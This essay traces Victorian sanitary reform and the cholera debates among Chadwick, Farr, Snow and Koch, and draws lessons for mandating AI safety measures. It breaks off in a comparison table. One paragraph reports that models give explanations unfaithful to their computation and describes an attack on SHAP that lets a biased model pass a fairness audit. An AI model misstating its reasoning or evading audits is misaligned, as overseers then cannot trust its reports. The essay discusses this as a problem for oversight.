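# How sanitary reform became compulsory before germ theory was settled, and what that suggests for AI safety

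## Victorian towns, three theories of disease, and the question for AI

Sanitary reform was the nineteenth-century movement to prevent disease by building sewers, drains and piped water supplies in towns. It took shape in Britain in the 1830s and 1840s and reached large cities in Europe, the Americas, Asia and Africa before 1900. In Britain, only a few officials argued for it at first, but it eventually became a legal duty for every town. For most of that time, doctors disagreed about what caused the diseases it was meant to prevent. By about 1880, 95 per cent of the towns in England and Wales with more than 10,000 people had waterworks of some kind, though not every house in them had a pipe (Gallardo-Albarrán, 2024, *The global sanitary revolution in historical perspective*). The theory that living microbes cause diseases such as cholera became widely accepted only after that.

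This order of events is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because governments and companies are now deciding which safety measures AI developers must take, and no accepted theory explains how the most capable AI models will behave.

### A town in the 1840s

Britain's industrial towns grew much faster than their drainage. In the parish of Birmingham, more than 50,000 people lived in some 2,000 courts, cramped yards with houses on all sides, often unpaved, with a pigsty next to an open privy. One district of Manchester had 33 privies for 7,095 people. These figures are from The National Archives' *Report into towns 1842*, which, despite its title, contains extracts from an official report of 1845. Sunderland had 182 public middensteads, open pits for excrement, ashes and refuse, and some of them were in the basement of a house where people slept upstairs. The contents usually lay rotting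 until there was enough for a wagonload, which farmers bought as manure.

Most houses with any sanitary arrangement used a cesspool, a pit that held excrement until someone dug it out. Towns had built their sewers for rainwater, and several of the larger towns fined anyone who connected a house drain to one. In 1843 the government appointed the Health of Towns Commission, a royal commission that sent questions to fifty towns with high death rates and then sent a commissioner to each. According to a medical journal's review of the commission's *First Report of the Commissioners* (1844), drainage was decidedly bad in 42 of the fifty towns, and the water supply was good in 6, indifferent in 13 and bad in 31. Wigan, Rochdale and Bolton had no maps of their sewers. In Preston it took several weeks of opening up the streets to find out where the sewers ran and how deep they were.

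Water came for a few hours a day, or on alternate days. Poorer families fetched it from a shared stand-pipe, and the commission complained in its *Second Report of the Commissioners* (1845) that people who were out at work when the water came on missed it. The same river was often both the drain and the water supply. Dr Clark, a chemistry professor from Aberdeen, told the commission that filters could not remove the organic matter that sewers put into the water, and that he had counted fifteen small creatures with the naked eye in a quarter of a pint of London water. He also thought that people worried too much about the sewage, since air and alkalis in the river would probably break it down.

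Life expectancy at birth in the 1850s was 31 years in Liverpool and 32 in Manchester, according to *Infant mortality and social causality* (Nosrati, Kelly and Szreter, 2024). National life expectancy had stopped rising in the 1820s and stayed flat for about half a century.

### Three theories of disease

Doctors now know that cholera and typhoid are bacterial infections that spread when people swallow traces of other people's faeces. Someone with cholera passes huge numbers of the bacterium in watery diarrhoea. If a cesspool leaks into a well, or a sewer empties upstream of a waterworks, the bacteria reach other people's drinking water. Cholera can kill within twelve hours of the first symptoms. Typhoid is a fever that develops more slowly, and some people go on shedding the bacterium long after they recover. Bad smells cause neither disease, and clear, pleasant water can carry both.

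Nobody had this account in 1840. Three theories competed over the following decades:

- Miasma theory held that disease came from bad air given off by rotting matter. The remedies that followed from it were cleaning, drainage and ventilation.
- Contagion theory held that disease passed from person to person, directly or through objects such as bedding. It pointed towards isolating the sick and holding ships and travellers in quarantine.
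- Germ theory holds that specific living microbes cause specific diseases. Doctors widely accepted it from the 1880s, and it gave engineers a reason to filter and disinfect water that already looked clean.

In practice people mixed the theories of miasma and contagion. Thomas Southwood Smith, a London doctor and a leading believer in miasma, also wanted separate cholera hospitals so that patients would not infect others in the workhouse. Bastos (2024) describes this in *Eradicating the germs of pauperism* and adds that fever hospitals multiplied while official policy favoured drains. The Scottish doctor William Alison pressed a third explanation, that poverty itself made people ill. Nosrati and colleagues argue that the engineering programme of the 1840s pushed this idea out of British policy for decades.

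### What makes infrastructure mandatory

Mandatory infrastructure means physical works and permanent services that the law requires someone to build, pay for and maintain. A permissive law allows an authority to act but does not require it to. British towns paid for local services through the rates, a tax on property, so the people who would pay for a sewer often had a strong say in whether the town built one.

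A legal requirement alone did not make a service mandatory in this full sense. Until 1842, a Liverpool law required scavengers, or street cleaners, to clean every street twice a week, but throughout that time they cleaned the minor streets only once a week. Emergency powers also fell short. Towns and parishes set up around 1,200 local boards of health during the cholera epidemic of 1831 and 1832, but the law behind them expired when the epidemic ended.

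### Chadwick's report of 1842

Edwin Chadwick, a barrister and follower of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, did the most to make drainage national policy. He was secretary of the Poor Law Commission, which supervised relief for the destitute, and he took up public health because of the cost of that relief. When disease killed or disabled a wage-earner, the family went on relief and the ratepayers paid. In 1838 three doctors reported to his commission on fever in London. In August 1839 the Home Secretary ordered a wider inquiry, which Chadwick ran.

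Chadwick published the results in July 1842 in his *Report to Her Majesty's Principal Secretary of State for the Home Department*, better known as the report on the sanitary condition of the labouring population. According to Bastos, it sold more than 100,000 copies. Its conclusions, which The Victorian Web reprints, start from miasma theory, blaming epidemic disease chiefly on "atmospheric impurities" from decomposing animal and vegetable matter, together with damp, filth and overcrowding. Chadwick denied that low wages were the main cause, because epidemics had been just as deadly in years of high employment. He claimed that such disease almost disappeared where drainage and cleaning removed the impurities completely.

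His remedy was one connected system. Until then men with shovels and carts had removed refuse, which was slow and dear, and Chadwick saw that cost as the main obstacle. He proposed to let water do the work:

1. A waterworks pipes water into every house.
2. Used water carries excrement and refuse from the house into a drain.
3. The drain empties into a sewer with enough flow to keep itself clean.
4. The sewer takes everything out of the town, where farmers use it as manure.

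Each part of the system depends on the others. Drains silt up without plenty of water, and the Health of Towns Commission found sewers that served only as long cesspools for this reason. Chadwick estimated that using water could cut the cost of removing waste to a twentieth or a thirtieth. He wanted qualified civil engineers in charge, with planning based on natural drainage areas rather than parish boundaries. He also wanted the cost spread over the years in which people would benefit, and a district medical officer who did not depend on private practice. He thought the labouring classes would gain at least thirteen more years of life.

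Some of Chadwick's numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. Registered deaths from epidemic and similar diseases in England and Wales came to 56,461 in 1838, which he compared to emptying the county of Westmorland every year. In 1843, a reviewer in a medical journal admired the *General Report on the Sanatory Condition of the Labouring Population* but called the comparison an exaggeration, because the dead were mostly small children. In Manchester in 1839, scarlatina, measles, whooping cough and smallpox killed 1,484 people, only 132 of whom were older than five.

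The plan also had a physical flaw at its fourth step, where many towns let the sewage run into the nearest river instead of sending it to farms. London's sewers discharged into the Thames, which Bastos holds made the spread of cholera worse. Someone who thinks foul air is the danger would see getting filth out of the streets quickly as a success, even when it ends up in the drinking water.

### From the first cholera epidemic to the First World War

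Compulsion came in stages. *The Rise of State Preventive Medicine* (1917) describes the first Public Health Act as the groundwork of British sanitary law, and adds that it needed much strengthening by later Acts. The main dates are these:

- 1831: Cholera reaches England in October, through the port of Sunderland.
- 1832: The epidemic ends. In December the government disbands its central board of health.
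- 1836: Parliament founds the General Register Office, which begins to record deaths and their causes across England and Wales.
- 1842: Chadwick publishes his report.
- 1844 and 1845: The Health of Towns Commission publishes its two reports.
- 1848: Parliament passes the Public Health Act, which creates the General Board of Health. Cholera returns and lasts into 1849.
- 1853 to 1854: A third epidemic strikes. The physician John Snow links deaths in one part of London to a street pump. Chadwick resigns.
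- 1858: The stench of the Thames in summer, the "Great Stink", reaches Parliament. In the same year the General Board of Health comes to an end.
- 1866: Cholera comes back for the last of its great English epidemics, and Parliament passes a stronger sanitary law.
- 1872 and 1875: Two more Public Health Acts divide the whole country into sanitary authorities, each with a medical officer of health.
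- 1880s: Germ theory gains wide acceptance.
- 1892: Cholera devastates Hamburg, which supplies unfiltered river water. Its neighbour Altona filters water from the same river and escapes.
- 1911: Some 95 per cent of the larger towns in England and Wales have sewerage systems.
- 1914: Arthur Newsholme, the medical head of the central health department, reports on infant deaths in Lancashire, where some workers still empty pails of excrement into brick tanks.

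### The question for AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, and hundreds of millions of people use them. The history of sanitary reform bears on whether a society can sensibly make safety measures compulsory before it understands the danger, and if so, which measures. Laws already require some of the main candidates, and companies adopt others by choice.

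- An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves.
- An incident report is a record of a harm or near miss that involved an AI system.
- Security of model weights means stopping thieves from copying the numbers that make up a trained model.
- Staged release means giving a model to a few users first and to more as evidence about its safety comes in.
- Monitoring means watching how a model behaves, and what people do with it, once it is in use.
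- An audit is a check of a developer's safety claims and controls. An external auditor is an outside body that does it.

The theory of AI is unsettled in the sense that engineers know the training procedure and can read every number in the finished model, but nobody can yet derive from either how the model will behave in new conditions. The available explanations can also mislead. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) cites evidence that models give plausible reasons that do not match the computation behind an answer, and that many parts of a model can share one function, which makes it hard to tell which part caused what. It also cites an attack on SHAP, a method that scores how much each input contributed to a result. The attack cut the apparent importance of race by 90 per cent without changing any output, so a biased model could pass a fairness audit.

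The situation with AI is only partly like that of 1842. Chadwick's contemporaries disagreed about what was causing disease deaths, but clerks were already counting tens of thousands of those deaths a year. There is no similar count for the gravest harms that people fear from AI, because those harms have not happened.

Two papers have drawn the comparison with public health. *Accountability Infrastructure* (Lubin and Gilbert, 2023) is closer to the sanitary story and concerns online platforms, a term Lubin and Gilbert stretch to include ChatGPT. They separate acute harms, such as a threatening post, from structural harms, such as damage to the mental health of a whole group of users. They argue that content moderation, in which reviewers judge posts one at a time, can deal with acute harms but not structural ones, because structural harms come from a system that promotes whatever holds attention.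 In their analogy, the posts are the water, the websites are the pumps, and the feedback between users and recommendations is the risk of infection.

Lubin and Gilbert conclude from this history that people must be able to measure a harm before they can fully explain it, and that explanations then have to develop alongside the means to intervene. They note that nineteenth-century reformers had no agreed mechanism for disease but agreed on the goal of preventing mass deaths, and could check their progress against census data. Lubin and Gilbert therefore want companies to run randomised trials of their own products, measuring users' health as well as the usual growth. They would begin with mental health and social trust, where they expect the broadest agreement. In their comparison, platform auditors would do the work of health inspectors, and data scientists and ethnographers would do the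 work of epidemiologists.

The British record supports the point about measurement, but not their treatment of miasma theory. They concede that Chadwick and Florence Nightingale used the theory to argue for cleaner streets and hospitals, but say that it served more often as an excuse for leaving dirty districts alone. Yet Chadwick's whole programme of drains and piped water rested on it. Bastos's evidence does support a narrower charge, that blaming bad air gave officials a reason to avoid quarantines, which would have interrupted trade.

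Tempest-Walters draws a different lesson, that statistics can justify action before the mechanism is known. He cites Snow, who identified contaminated water without knowing of the bacterium in it, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who found a century later that smokers had 9 to 30 times the usual risk of lung cancer. The US Surgeon General's report on smoking followed in 1964, decades before anyone worked out how smoke causes cancer at the molecular level. By analogy, he proposes recording in a standard form the advice that AI systems give to professionals and looking for patterns of error, without examining the model's internals. So far this is a research design, and he acknowledges that the analogy is weak in one respect, because one AI model would be grading another.

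Both papers cite Snow, and Lubin and Gilbert treat his work as the turning point in their history. Parliament had passed the first Public Health Act six years before Snow's work on the street pump, and the people who wrote the Act believed in miasma.

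## The dispute over what caused cholera, 1831 to 1892

When cholera reached England in 1831, contagion was the first explanation considered, but it did not convince most doctors. *Simulating long-term impacts of mortality shocks* (El Karoui, Hadji and Kaakai, 2021) reports that the epidemic killed more than 21,000 people in England and Wales and about 100,000 in France. The older form of contagion theory held that disease passed only by touch or by breathing close to a patient. *There's Something in the Air, Part 2* (Social Science Space, 2024) points out that this did not explain well why outbreaks appeared in distant places with no apparent link.

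In 1832 some men tested contagion on themselves by tasting and drinking cholera patients' excretions, and stayed well. Washerwomen who handled patients' clothes did not seem to suffer more than anyone else. The physician Edmund Parkes still cited these facts in 1864 as grounds for his early doubts, in a passage that Eyler (2001) quotes in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*.

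In France, Alexandre Moreau de Jonnès told his government in 1831 that cholera was beyond doubt contagious, but few people listened. French statisticians later found more deaths on one side of a street in Chaillot, in Paris, than on the other. They attributed the difference to class, since workers lived on one side and wealthier people on the other. El Karoui and colleagues cite a 1992 reanalysis of the data, which found that only one side had polluted water from the Seine. London's statisticians soon had the same difficulty separating the effects of where people lived from the effects of what they drank.

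### Farr's elevation law

Cholera returned in 1848, and in 1849 alone it killed 53,293 people in England and Wales. William Farr, the statistician at the General Register Office, analysed the epidemic in an 1852 report (extracts republished as *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation*). According to Eyler, Farr found that 80 per cent of the deaths fell in 137 of the 623 registration districts, and that coastal districts had about three times the death rate of inland ones. The worst areas, which Farr called cholera fields, included London, Bristol, Liverpool, Hull and Plymouth. *Cholera as a ‘sanitary test’ of British cities, 1831–1866* notes that these fields excluded most of the manufacturing towns of Lancashire and the West Riding of Yorkshire, so factories and crowding could not be the whole explanation.

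Farr thought that height was the key. He grouped London's districts by their average height above the high-water mark of the Thames, and the death rate fell steadily as the ground rose. He then found a formula for it:

C = C′ × (e′ + a) / (e + a)

Here C and C′ are the death rates at two heights, e and e′, and a is a constant of 12.8 feet. If 99 people in 10,000 die at 10 feet, the formula gives 99 × 22.8 / 102.8, or about 22, at 90 feet. Farr explained the constant as the height, perhaps 13 feet, that houses raised people above the soil, so deaths fell in inverse proportion to the height at which people actually lived.

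| Height above high water (feet) | Deaths per 10,000, observed | Deaths per 10,000, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 177 | 174 |
| 10 | 102 | 99 |
| 30 | 65 | 53 |
| 50 | 34 | 34 |
| 70 | 27 | 27 |
| 90 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 17 | 20 |
| 350 | 7 | 6 |

This was what Farr's theory led him to expect. By the 1840s the leading sanitary reformers no longer thought that rotting matter caused disease by itself. Farr drew on the German chemist Justus Liebig, who explained fermentation as a chemical process that spreads through suitable material, as yeast acts on malt. Farr supposed that a specific but non-living substance, which he called cholerine, acted on filth in the same way. In his account, a river collects more refuse from each town it passes, and the low ground near its mouth drains badly and becomes saturated. Vapour rises from it and thins out as it climbs, so people at the bottom of the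 valley would breathe the strongest dose. Farr also used the Royal Observatory's estimates of how much water evaporated from the Thames.

The law also predicted new data. At Farr's request, William Duncan, Liverpool's medical officer of health, grouped the city's districts by elevation and found a similar pattern, as *Law of Cholera* (1854) reports. When cholera returned to London in 1853, it killed 31 people in 100,000 on ground below 20 feet, 16 between 20 and 40 feet, and 3 between 80 and 100 feet. *Mortality from Cholera Influenced by Elevation* (1854) found only one exception, Marylebone. The pattern held again in 1854. *Results of the Cholera in 1854* (1855) calculated that a life insurer could have used the 1849 figures to set premiums of £12 per £1,000 insured on the lowest ground and £2 on the highest.

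Low-lying districts also tended to have dirtier drinking water, which made the effects of height and water hard to separate. Farr sorted the districts by water supply as well as by height. In the six that drew from the Thames upstream, at Kew and Hammersmith, 15 people in 10,000 died. In the twenty that used other rivers and springs, the rate was 48. In the twelve that drew from the Thames between Battersea and Waterloo Bridge, among the sewer outfalls, it was 123. Most of those twelve were also low-lying. Of the nine lowest districts in London, eight got water from the Lambeth and Southwark companies, which drew from the stretch among the outfalls. The ninth was Westminster, where the Chelsea company filtered its water carefully, and it had the lowest death rate of the nine.

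Snow had argued by 1849 that height affected cholera in London only through the drinking water. Farr decided that height had a more constant relation with deaths than water did, and treated dirty water as one more source of vapour. Bingham, Verlander and Cheal (2004), in *John Snow, William Farr and the 1849 outbreak of cholera*, reanalysed Farr's data using logistic regression, a method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. They found that height, water supply and poverty each had a separate effect, and that water arguably deserved the most attention. Height was therefore only partly standing in for water supply. One likely reason it had a separate effect is that people near the river often dipped their buckets straight into it, whatever company served the district.

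### Snow and the two water companies

John Snow, a London doctor who specialised in anaesthetics, worked out his theory of cholera from its symptoms before he had much statistical evidence. Most epidemic diseases began with fever, which suggested a poison in the blood, but cholera began in the gut. Early cases also seemed to respond to chalk and opium, which Snow took to act on the gut directly. He concluded that patients swallowed the poison, that it multiplied inside them, and that it left in their diarrhoea. A family could then catch cholera from soiled hands and bedding, and a district could catch it if sewage got into the water supply.

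William Budd, a doctor in Bristol, published almost the same idea 29 days after Snow's first pamphlet and named a fungus as the cause. Other microscopists soon rejected his claim about the fungus. Eyler thinks this rejection persuaded Snow that only evidence from outbreaks would convince people.

Some of that evidence came from comparing the same town in two cholera epidemics. In 1832 Exeter took water from streams that received its sewage, and 347 people died. The town then built a waterworks two miles upriver, and 44 people died in 1849. Hull, by contrast, had scanty spring water in 1832, when about 300 people died. It then switched to a tidal river that carried the town's sewage back past the intake, and 1,178 died in 1849. Farr's report includes both cases and calls Snow's theory "in many respects the most important" anyone had yet proposed. But towns change in many ways over seventeen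 years, and two cases were not enough to settle the dispute.

South London offered a much better comparison. Two private water companies had competed there for years, so their pipes ran down the same streets and neighbours often had different suppliers. In 1849 both companies took sewage-laden water from the Thames in central London. In 1852 the Lambeth company moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of the tide and London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall company kept pumping from Battersea. Farr's office published the first figures to hint that the move had reduced cholera deaths. In the autumn of 1853, cholera killed 94 people in 100,000 in districts supplied only by Southwark and Vauxhall, against 61 in districts supplied by both companies.

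Snow realised he could compare houses in the same street that got their water from different companies. About 300,000 people lived in the area where the supplies mixed. Rich and poor used both companies, and tenants often did not know whose water they drank because the landlord paid the bill. Although the houses had not been assigned by lot, nobody had chosen a supplier with cholera in mind. The two groups were much like those an experimenter would have tried to create to test the effect of water.

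When cholera returned in July 1854, Snow got the addresses of the dead from the General Register Office and went from house to house to ask who supplied the water. In the first two sub-districts he tried, 44 people had died, 38 of them in houses with Southwark and Vauxhall water and four in houses with Lambeth water. When residents could not tell him, he took a sample home and added silver nitrate, which turns salt into a visible white solid. Southwark and Vauxhall's tidal water from Battersea contained about forty times as much salt as Lambeth's water from Thames Ditton. John Joseph Whiting, a medical man, helped him in districts that only Southwark and Vauxhall served.

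In the first four weeks, 286 people died in Southwark and Vauxhall houses and 14 in Lambeth houses, or 71 against 5 for every 10,000 houses. These are Snow's figures for the first seven weeks, to 26 August:

| Water supply | Houses | Deaths from cholera | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 37 |
| Rest of London | 256,423 | 1,422 | 59 |

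Snow made an error in the last row, where his own numbers give 55. The gap narrowed as the epidemic went on, from fourteenfold in the first four weeks to about fivefold in the second seven weeks. Snow expected this, since people with clean water at home could still catch cholera from a patient or from something they drank elsewhere.

Comparing deaths in 1849 and 1854 supported the same conclusion. In the twelve sub-districts that had only Southwark and Vauxhall water, cholera deaths rose from 2,261 to 2,458. In the sixteen mixed sub-districts, they fell from 3,905 to 2,547.

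Parkes found the study's main weakness when he reviewed Snow's book in 1855. Snow did not know how many houses each company supplied in the mixed streets, so to get his rates he had to divide by all the houses each company supplied, including those in districts with only one supplier. Those districts differed in elevation, income and housing, so the rates in the table do not come from the near-experiment. The salt test was also less reliable than Snow thought, because the amount of salt in the water at Battersea varied enormously over time.

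Parkes's objection was correct, but it cannot explain the whole gap. In the sixteen mixed sub-districts alone, Snow counted 525 deaths in Southwark and Vauxhall houses and 94 in Lambeth houses. Even if all 40,046 of Southwark and Vauxhall's houses had been in those sub-districts, its death rate there would have been 131 per 10,000 houses. Almost all of Lambeth's houses were there, which puts its rate at around 40. The true difference was therefore at least threefold, and probably much more. Snow later got better data and published the results by sub-district in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856). Poor riverside areas with mostly Lambeth water had few deaths, while the thinly populated and fairly genteel sub-districts of Clapham and Battersea, with Southwark and Vauxhall water, had many, which is the opposite of what bad air should have produced.

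### The Broad Street pump

Snow broke off this work for several days in September 1854 to investigate a sudden outbreak around Golden Square, in Soho. Brody, Rip and colleagues stress in *Map-making and myth-making in Broad Street* that he already had his hypothesis and went straight to the water supply. Most of the dead had drunk, or probably had drunk, from the public pump in Broad Street. Workers at a nearby brewery, who had their own water, escaped. A widow in Hampstead, miles from the outbreak, died after drinking water brought to her from Broad Street.

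The parish authorities removed the pump handle on 8 September. Removing it probably did little to stop the outbreak, which was already fading. New attacks had fallen from a peak of 143 on 1 September to 12 on 8 September, partly because so many residents had fled. Snow himself said that nobody could tell whether the well was still dangerous by then.

Snow's colleagues found the Hampstead case suggestive but the rest of his evidence weak. Parkes pointed out that almost any outbreak in London would have a well near its centre, because the city had so many. Snow had also found no physical sign of a leak. The following spring, a parish committee that included Snow opened up the ground and found a cesspool inches from the well's decayed lining. It belonged to 40 Broad Street, where a baby with diarrhoea had died on 2 September. Someone had rinsed the baby's nappies over the cesspool.

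### Why the official committee rejected Snow

The General Board of Health ran its own investigation, which Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues (1998) describe in *A Rivalry of Foulness*. The board's president, Benjamin Hall, set up a Committee for Scientific Inquiries with five eminent doctors, including Farr and John Simon, the medical officer of health for the City of London. All five had ties to the sanitary movement. The committee had far more money and help than Snow had, and its 1855 report had a 352-page scientific appendix.

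Much of the work was about air. James Glaisher, a meteorologist from Greenwich, plotted cholera deaths against temperature, pressure, wind, rain, fog and cloud. Observers at 23 stations in and around London measured humidity and ozone. Robert Dundas Thomson, a chemist, built a tank that drew air from a hospital ward through distilled water, to look for organisms under a microscope. He tested a full cholera ward, a half-full one and an empty one, and found tiny moving organisms called vibriones only in the air of the full ward. He refused to draw a conclusion from so few trials.

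The committee's scientists also came very close to finding the cause of cholera. Arthur Hassall, a microscopist, found vibriones in every sample he examined of cholera patients' watery stools. But he had also seen a few in healthy people, so he supposed that cholera gave them good conditions to multiply. In Florence in the same year, Filippo Pacini saw the same organisms and decided they were the cause. Bacteriologists now credit Pacini with the discovery.

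The evidence on water agreed with Snow's. Thomson and Hassall used different methods, and both rated Lambeth water the purest and Southwark and Vauxhall water among the worst. Yet the committee concluded that the pattern of cholera in London owed "less to the water than to the air". It said still air, high pressure and a warm river at night had together produced clouds of foul vapour over the low ground. It saw no proof that the Broad Street well was contaminated, or that people who drank from it had suffered more than neighbours who did not.

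That second complaint was fair at the time, because Snow had traced the dead but had not counted the healthy people who drank the same water. The Broad Street water also looked better than most. Hassall found few creatures in it, while Southwark and Vauxhall water was full of them. A chemist who judged danger by the amount of organic matter would have rated the well as fairly safe.

The deeper disagreement was about whether cholera needed one explanation or several. The committee accepted that sewage in water made cholera worse, but it thought a ferment of unknown origin could produce poison in either dirty air or dirty water, which usually occurred together. Snow ruled out air as a cause. To most doctors he seemed fixated on one idea. His theory also seemed to be directly contradicted by the experience of 1832, when people had swallowed cholera patients' discharges without harm.

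Historians still disagree about who reasoned better. Paneth and colleagues prefer Snow because his theory could be proved wrong. It would have been hard to defend if the healthy brewery workers had turned out to drink from the pump, whereas the ferment theory fitted almost any dirty street with cholera in it. Eyler thinks Snow was dogmatic by the standards of his day and ignored evidence against his theory, while Farr weighed all the evidence. Paneth and colleagues have the stronger case on method, since Snow did investigate exceptions in Soho. But Eyler is right that the evidence of 1855 was limited. It showed that customers of one water company were much more likely to die, but nobody had shown how the water killed them.

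Other careful investigators had the same difficulty. Henry Acland, who studied the 1854 outbreak in Oxford, charted cases against temperature, pressure, humidity, ozone and other conditions. Scientific American's *The Topography of Disease* reports that he found none that rose and fell with the number of cases. He thought dirty water mattered mainly because it could spoil the air, so he did not look closely at where people got their drinking water.

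Simon and Farr each came to accept part of Snow's view that water spread cholera. In 1856 Simon published an official study of South London with results much like Snow's. He too called it an experiment, on 500,000 people, but he did not mention Snow. He still held that both air and water carried the danger. Farr now wrote that cholera matter spread largely through water, "as well as through other channels", but he still thought most of it entered through the lungs. He pointed out that taps and cisterns gave off vapour in every room.

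### East London in 1866

Snow died in 1858. When the next epidemic reached London in 1866, Farr was one of the few champions of Snow's theory, and most of the city's medical officers of health were still sceptical. Farr's returns soon showed far more deaths than expected in the area that the East London Waterworks Company supplied. In one week 908 people died. He published the figures and pressed for an inquiry into the water.

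Official investigators found that the company had been illegally pumping from a reservoir at Old Ford, which it claimed it no longer used. Sewage from West Ham's new drains had got into the reservoir. *Cholera*, the recollection of someone who sent an investigator to the works, gives a different account, in which a large pump broke down and the company sent its customers water that had not passed through the filter bed. Eyler's account draws on the official inquiries and is safer to rely on for the source of the contamination, but in both accounts the company denied anything unusual until someone checked.

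The outbreak was hard to explain by elevation, weather or poverty, because deaths were extremely high only in this one company's area and were highest among people who got their water from Old Ford. Deaths then fell unusually fast, which Farr attributed to changes the company made to its supply after the death figures became public. Even so, according to El Karoui and colleagues, the medical officer tried to exonerate the company.

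Farr's second great report on cholera dealt briefly with age, income and weather and concentrated on water. He still listed four ways cholera could spread: personal contact, air, sewer vapour and water. But he now thought the first three together had caused no more than five deaths in 10,000 across London, and that water had determined the course of the epidemic. He had also changed his idea of the poison. He cited Pacini and Louis Pasteur, the French chemist who had argued that living organisms cause fermentation, and over the next few years his concept of cholerine became almost indistinguishable from that of a living microbe. *The Lancet* said in 1868 that he had made the water theory "irresistible".

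Farr never gave up the elevation law. A modified version appears in his reports on both later epidemics, and he did not accept Snow's view that it was a remarkable coincidence. Parkes also had reservations about Snow's theory, and in 1864 he still called it impossible to reconcile the history of cholera with a theory that left out the air entirely.

### Koch and Pettenkofer

In Germany the argument lasted another generation, largely because of Max von Pettenkofer, a professor of hygiene in Munich. Pettenkofer agreed that travellers carried some kind of cholera germ from place to place. But he held that it could not cause an epidemic until it had ripened in porous, polluted soil under a falling water table. He therefore believed that patients were not directly infectious and that drinking water hardly mattered. His theory offered an explanation for why cholera devastated some towns and skipped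 others on the same busy routes.

*Cholera*, a November 1873 review of the German debate, reports that Pettenkofer's reputation was influencing research in both Europe and India. It adds that he had changed several of his views and that a critic named Sander had just attacked the groundwater theory at length. British officials listened to Pettenkofer too. Paneth and colleagues quote Arthur Newsholme, who later blamed him for how little early sanitary advisers emphasized safe water.

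In 1883 Robert Koch, a German doctor who had already identified the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, went to Egypt and then India to study cholera. He found a comma-shaped bacillus in the intestines of people who had died of it. Pacini and Hassall had seen this kind of organism thirty years earlier. By early 1884 Koch could recognise it and grow it in pure culture, separate from other microbes, so he could look for it in water as well as in patients.

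Koch's proof was still incomplete. His own rules for showing that a microbe causes a disease required him to produce the disease with a pure culture, but he could not give cholera to laboratory animals. Pettenkofer could therefore accept that the bacillus played some part in cholera and still insist that it needed the right soil.

### Hamburg and Altona in 1892

Hamburg had done much of what sanitary reformers asked for. It had modern sewers from 1842 and a waterworks from 1849, according to Gallardo-Albarrán. It took its water from the river Elbe upstream of the city and piped it to houses unfiltered.

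Cholera broke out in Hamburg in August 1892. *Annotations* (1892), published in the medical weekly *The Hospital*, reported 340 new cases on a single Tuesday, 130 of them fatal. The imperial government sent Koch from Berlin, and he confirmed that the disease was Asiatic cholera. The epidemic killed more than 8,000 people.

Altona was a separate town on Hamburg's western edge. It drew its water from the Elbe below Hamburg, after the river had received the sewage of nearly 800,000 people, so its raw water was far worse than Hamburg's. But Altona filtered the water slowly through beds of sand. The boundary between the towns ran along one street. *The Hospital* reported in December 1893, in *The Book World of Medicine and Science*, that cholera was rampant in the houses on Hamburg's supply, while there was not one case on the Altona side among those with Altona water.

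The two sides of that street had the same soil, groundwater and air, so neither Pettenkofer's theory nor miasma theory could explain why cholera stopped in the middle of the road. The comparison also separated the risk of infection from the dirtiness of the source. Snow's comparison of the two South London companies could not, because the company with the more dangerous water also had the dirtier water. Altona's river water was the dirtier, but filtering it through sand made it safe. When cholera later flared up in Altona too, investigators traced it to a filter that had frozen and stopped holding back the bacteria.

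Pettenkofer did not change his mind. In October 1892, aged 73, he drank a culture of Koch's bacilli to show that they could not cause cholera without the right local conditions. He had mild diarrhoea and recovered. His pupil Rudolf Emmerich repeated the experiment, became more seriously ill, and also recovered. Like the men who swallowed cholera evacuations in 1832, they had shown that the germ does not make everyone dangerously ill, but not that it is harmless. In 1904 a German court still treated Emmerich as an expert, calling both him and Koch to testify about a typhoid outbreak that had made 3,231 people ill in Gelsenkirchen, according to *The institutionalisation of infection prevention and control in Germany*. The defendants were managers of the local waterworks.

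## Choosing measures that rival theories both support

The judges in Gelsenkirchen had to reach a verdict while their expert witnesses disagreed. Town councils had faced the same problem since the 1830s, and many acted on whatever their own doctors believed. But some works were worth building whichever theory was right, so a council could order them without waiting for the doctors to agree.

### How a wrong theory led to useful works

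Believers in miasma were wrong about the cause of cholera, but they targeted the right material, because the excrement that made the smell also carried the infection. A town that carried away its excrement to get rid of the smell therefore got rid of the infection too, as long as nobody drank the water it ended up in.

Something similar happened in a Vienna maternity ward in 1847. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis thought that particles from corpses were killing new mothers, so he made doctors wash their hands in chlorinated lime after leaving the dissecting room. He chose it because it removed the smell of corpses. It also kills bacteria, and the death rate among mothers on the ward fell from about 11 per cent in 1846 to about 1 per cent in 1848.

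Smell did not always indicate infection, and neither did appearance. The contaminated water from the Broad Street pump looked better than most of London's. Lubin and Gilbert add that germ theory let people understand how a slaughterhouse with little smell might spread disease while a putrid neighbourhood with no dangerous bacteria escaped it. An inspector relying on smell would have targeted the neighbourhood instead of the slaughterhouse.

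Miasma theory also gave reformers a legal argument against owners who objected that what they kept in their own yards was their own business. Lubin and Gilbert quote John Simon, the City of London's medical officer, who replied that a man who made offensive smells was spoiling air that was "the common property of his neighbourhood". The same argument applies to a shared well or river, so reformers could keep using it when they changed their minds about the cause of disease.

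### Six measures under three theories

The table below shows how useful each measure should have been if each theory were true. Waterborne theory here means Snow's account, in which people swallow the poison, usually in water. Doctors often held a mixture of these views.

| Measure | Miasma theory | Contagion theory | Waterborne theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewers with a distant outfall | Large benefit: rotting matter leaves the town | Slight benefit: fewer people share a filthy privy | Large benefit, if the outfall is well away from every water intake |
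| Filtered water | Small benefit: less organic matter to give off vapour | No effect | Large benefit |
| Flushing cesspools into the river | Benefit: filth leaves the houses quickly | Little effect | Serious harm where people drink from the river |
| Street cleaning | Benefit | Little effect | Slight benefit: less filth washes into wells |
| Quarantine | Harm: it costs trade and shuts people up in foul air | Large benefit | Some benefit before the first case arrives, little once the water is infected |
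| Disinfection | Benefit, if it removes smells | Benefit for bedding, clothes and rooms | Benefit for patients' discharges and soiled linen, little for streets |

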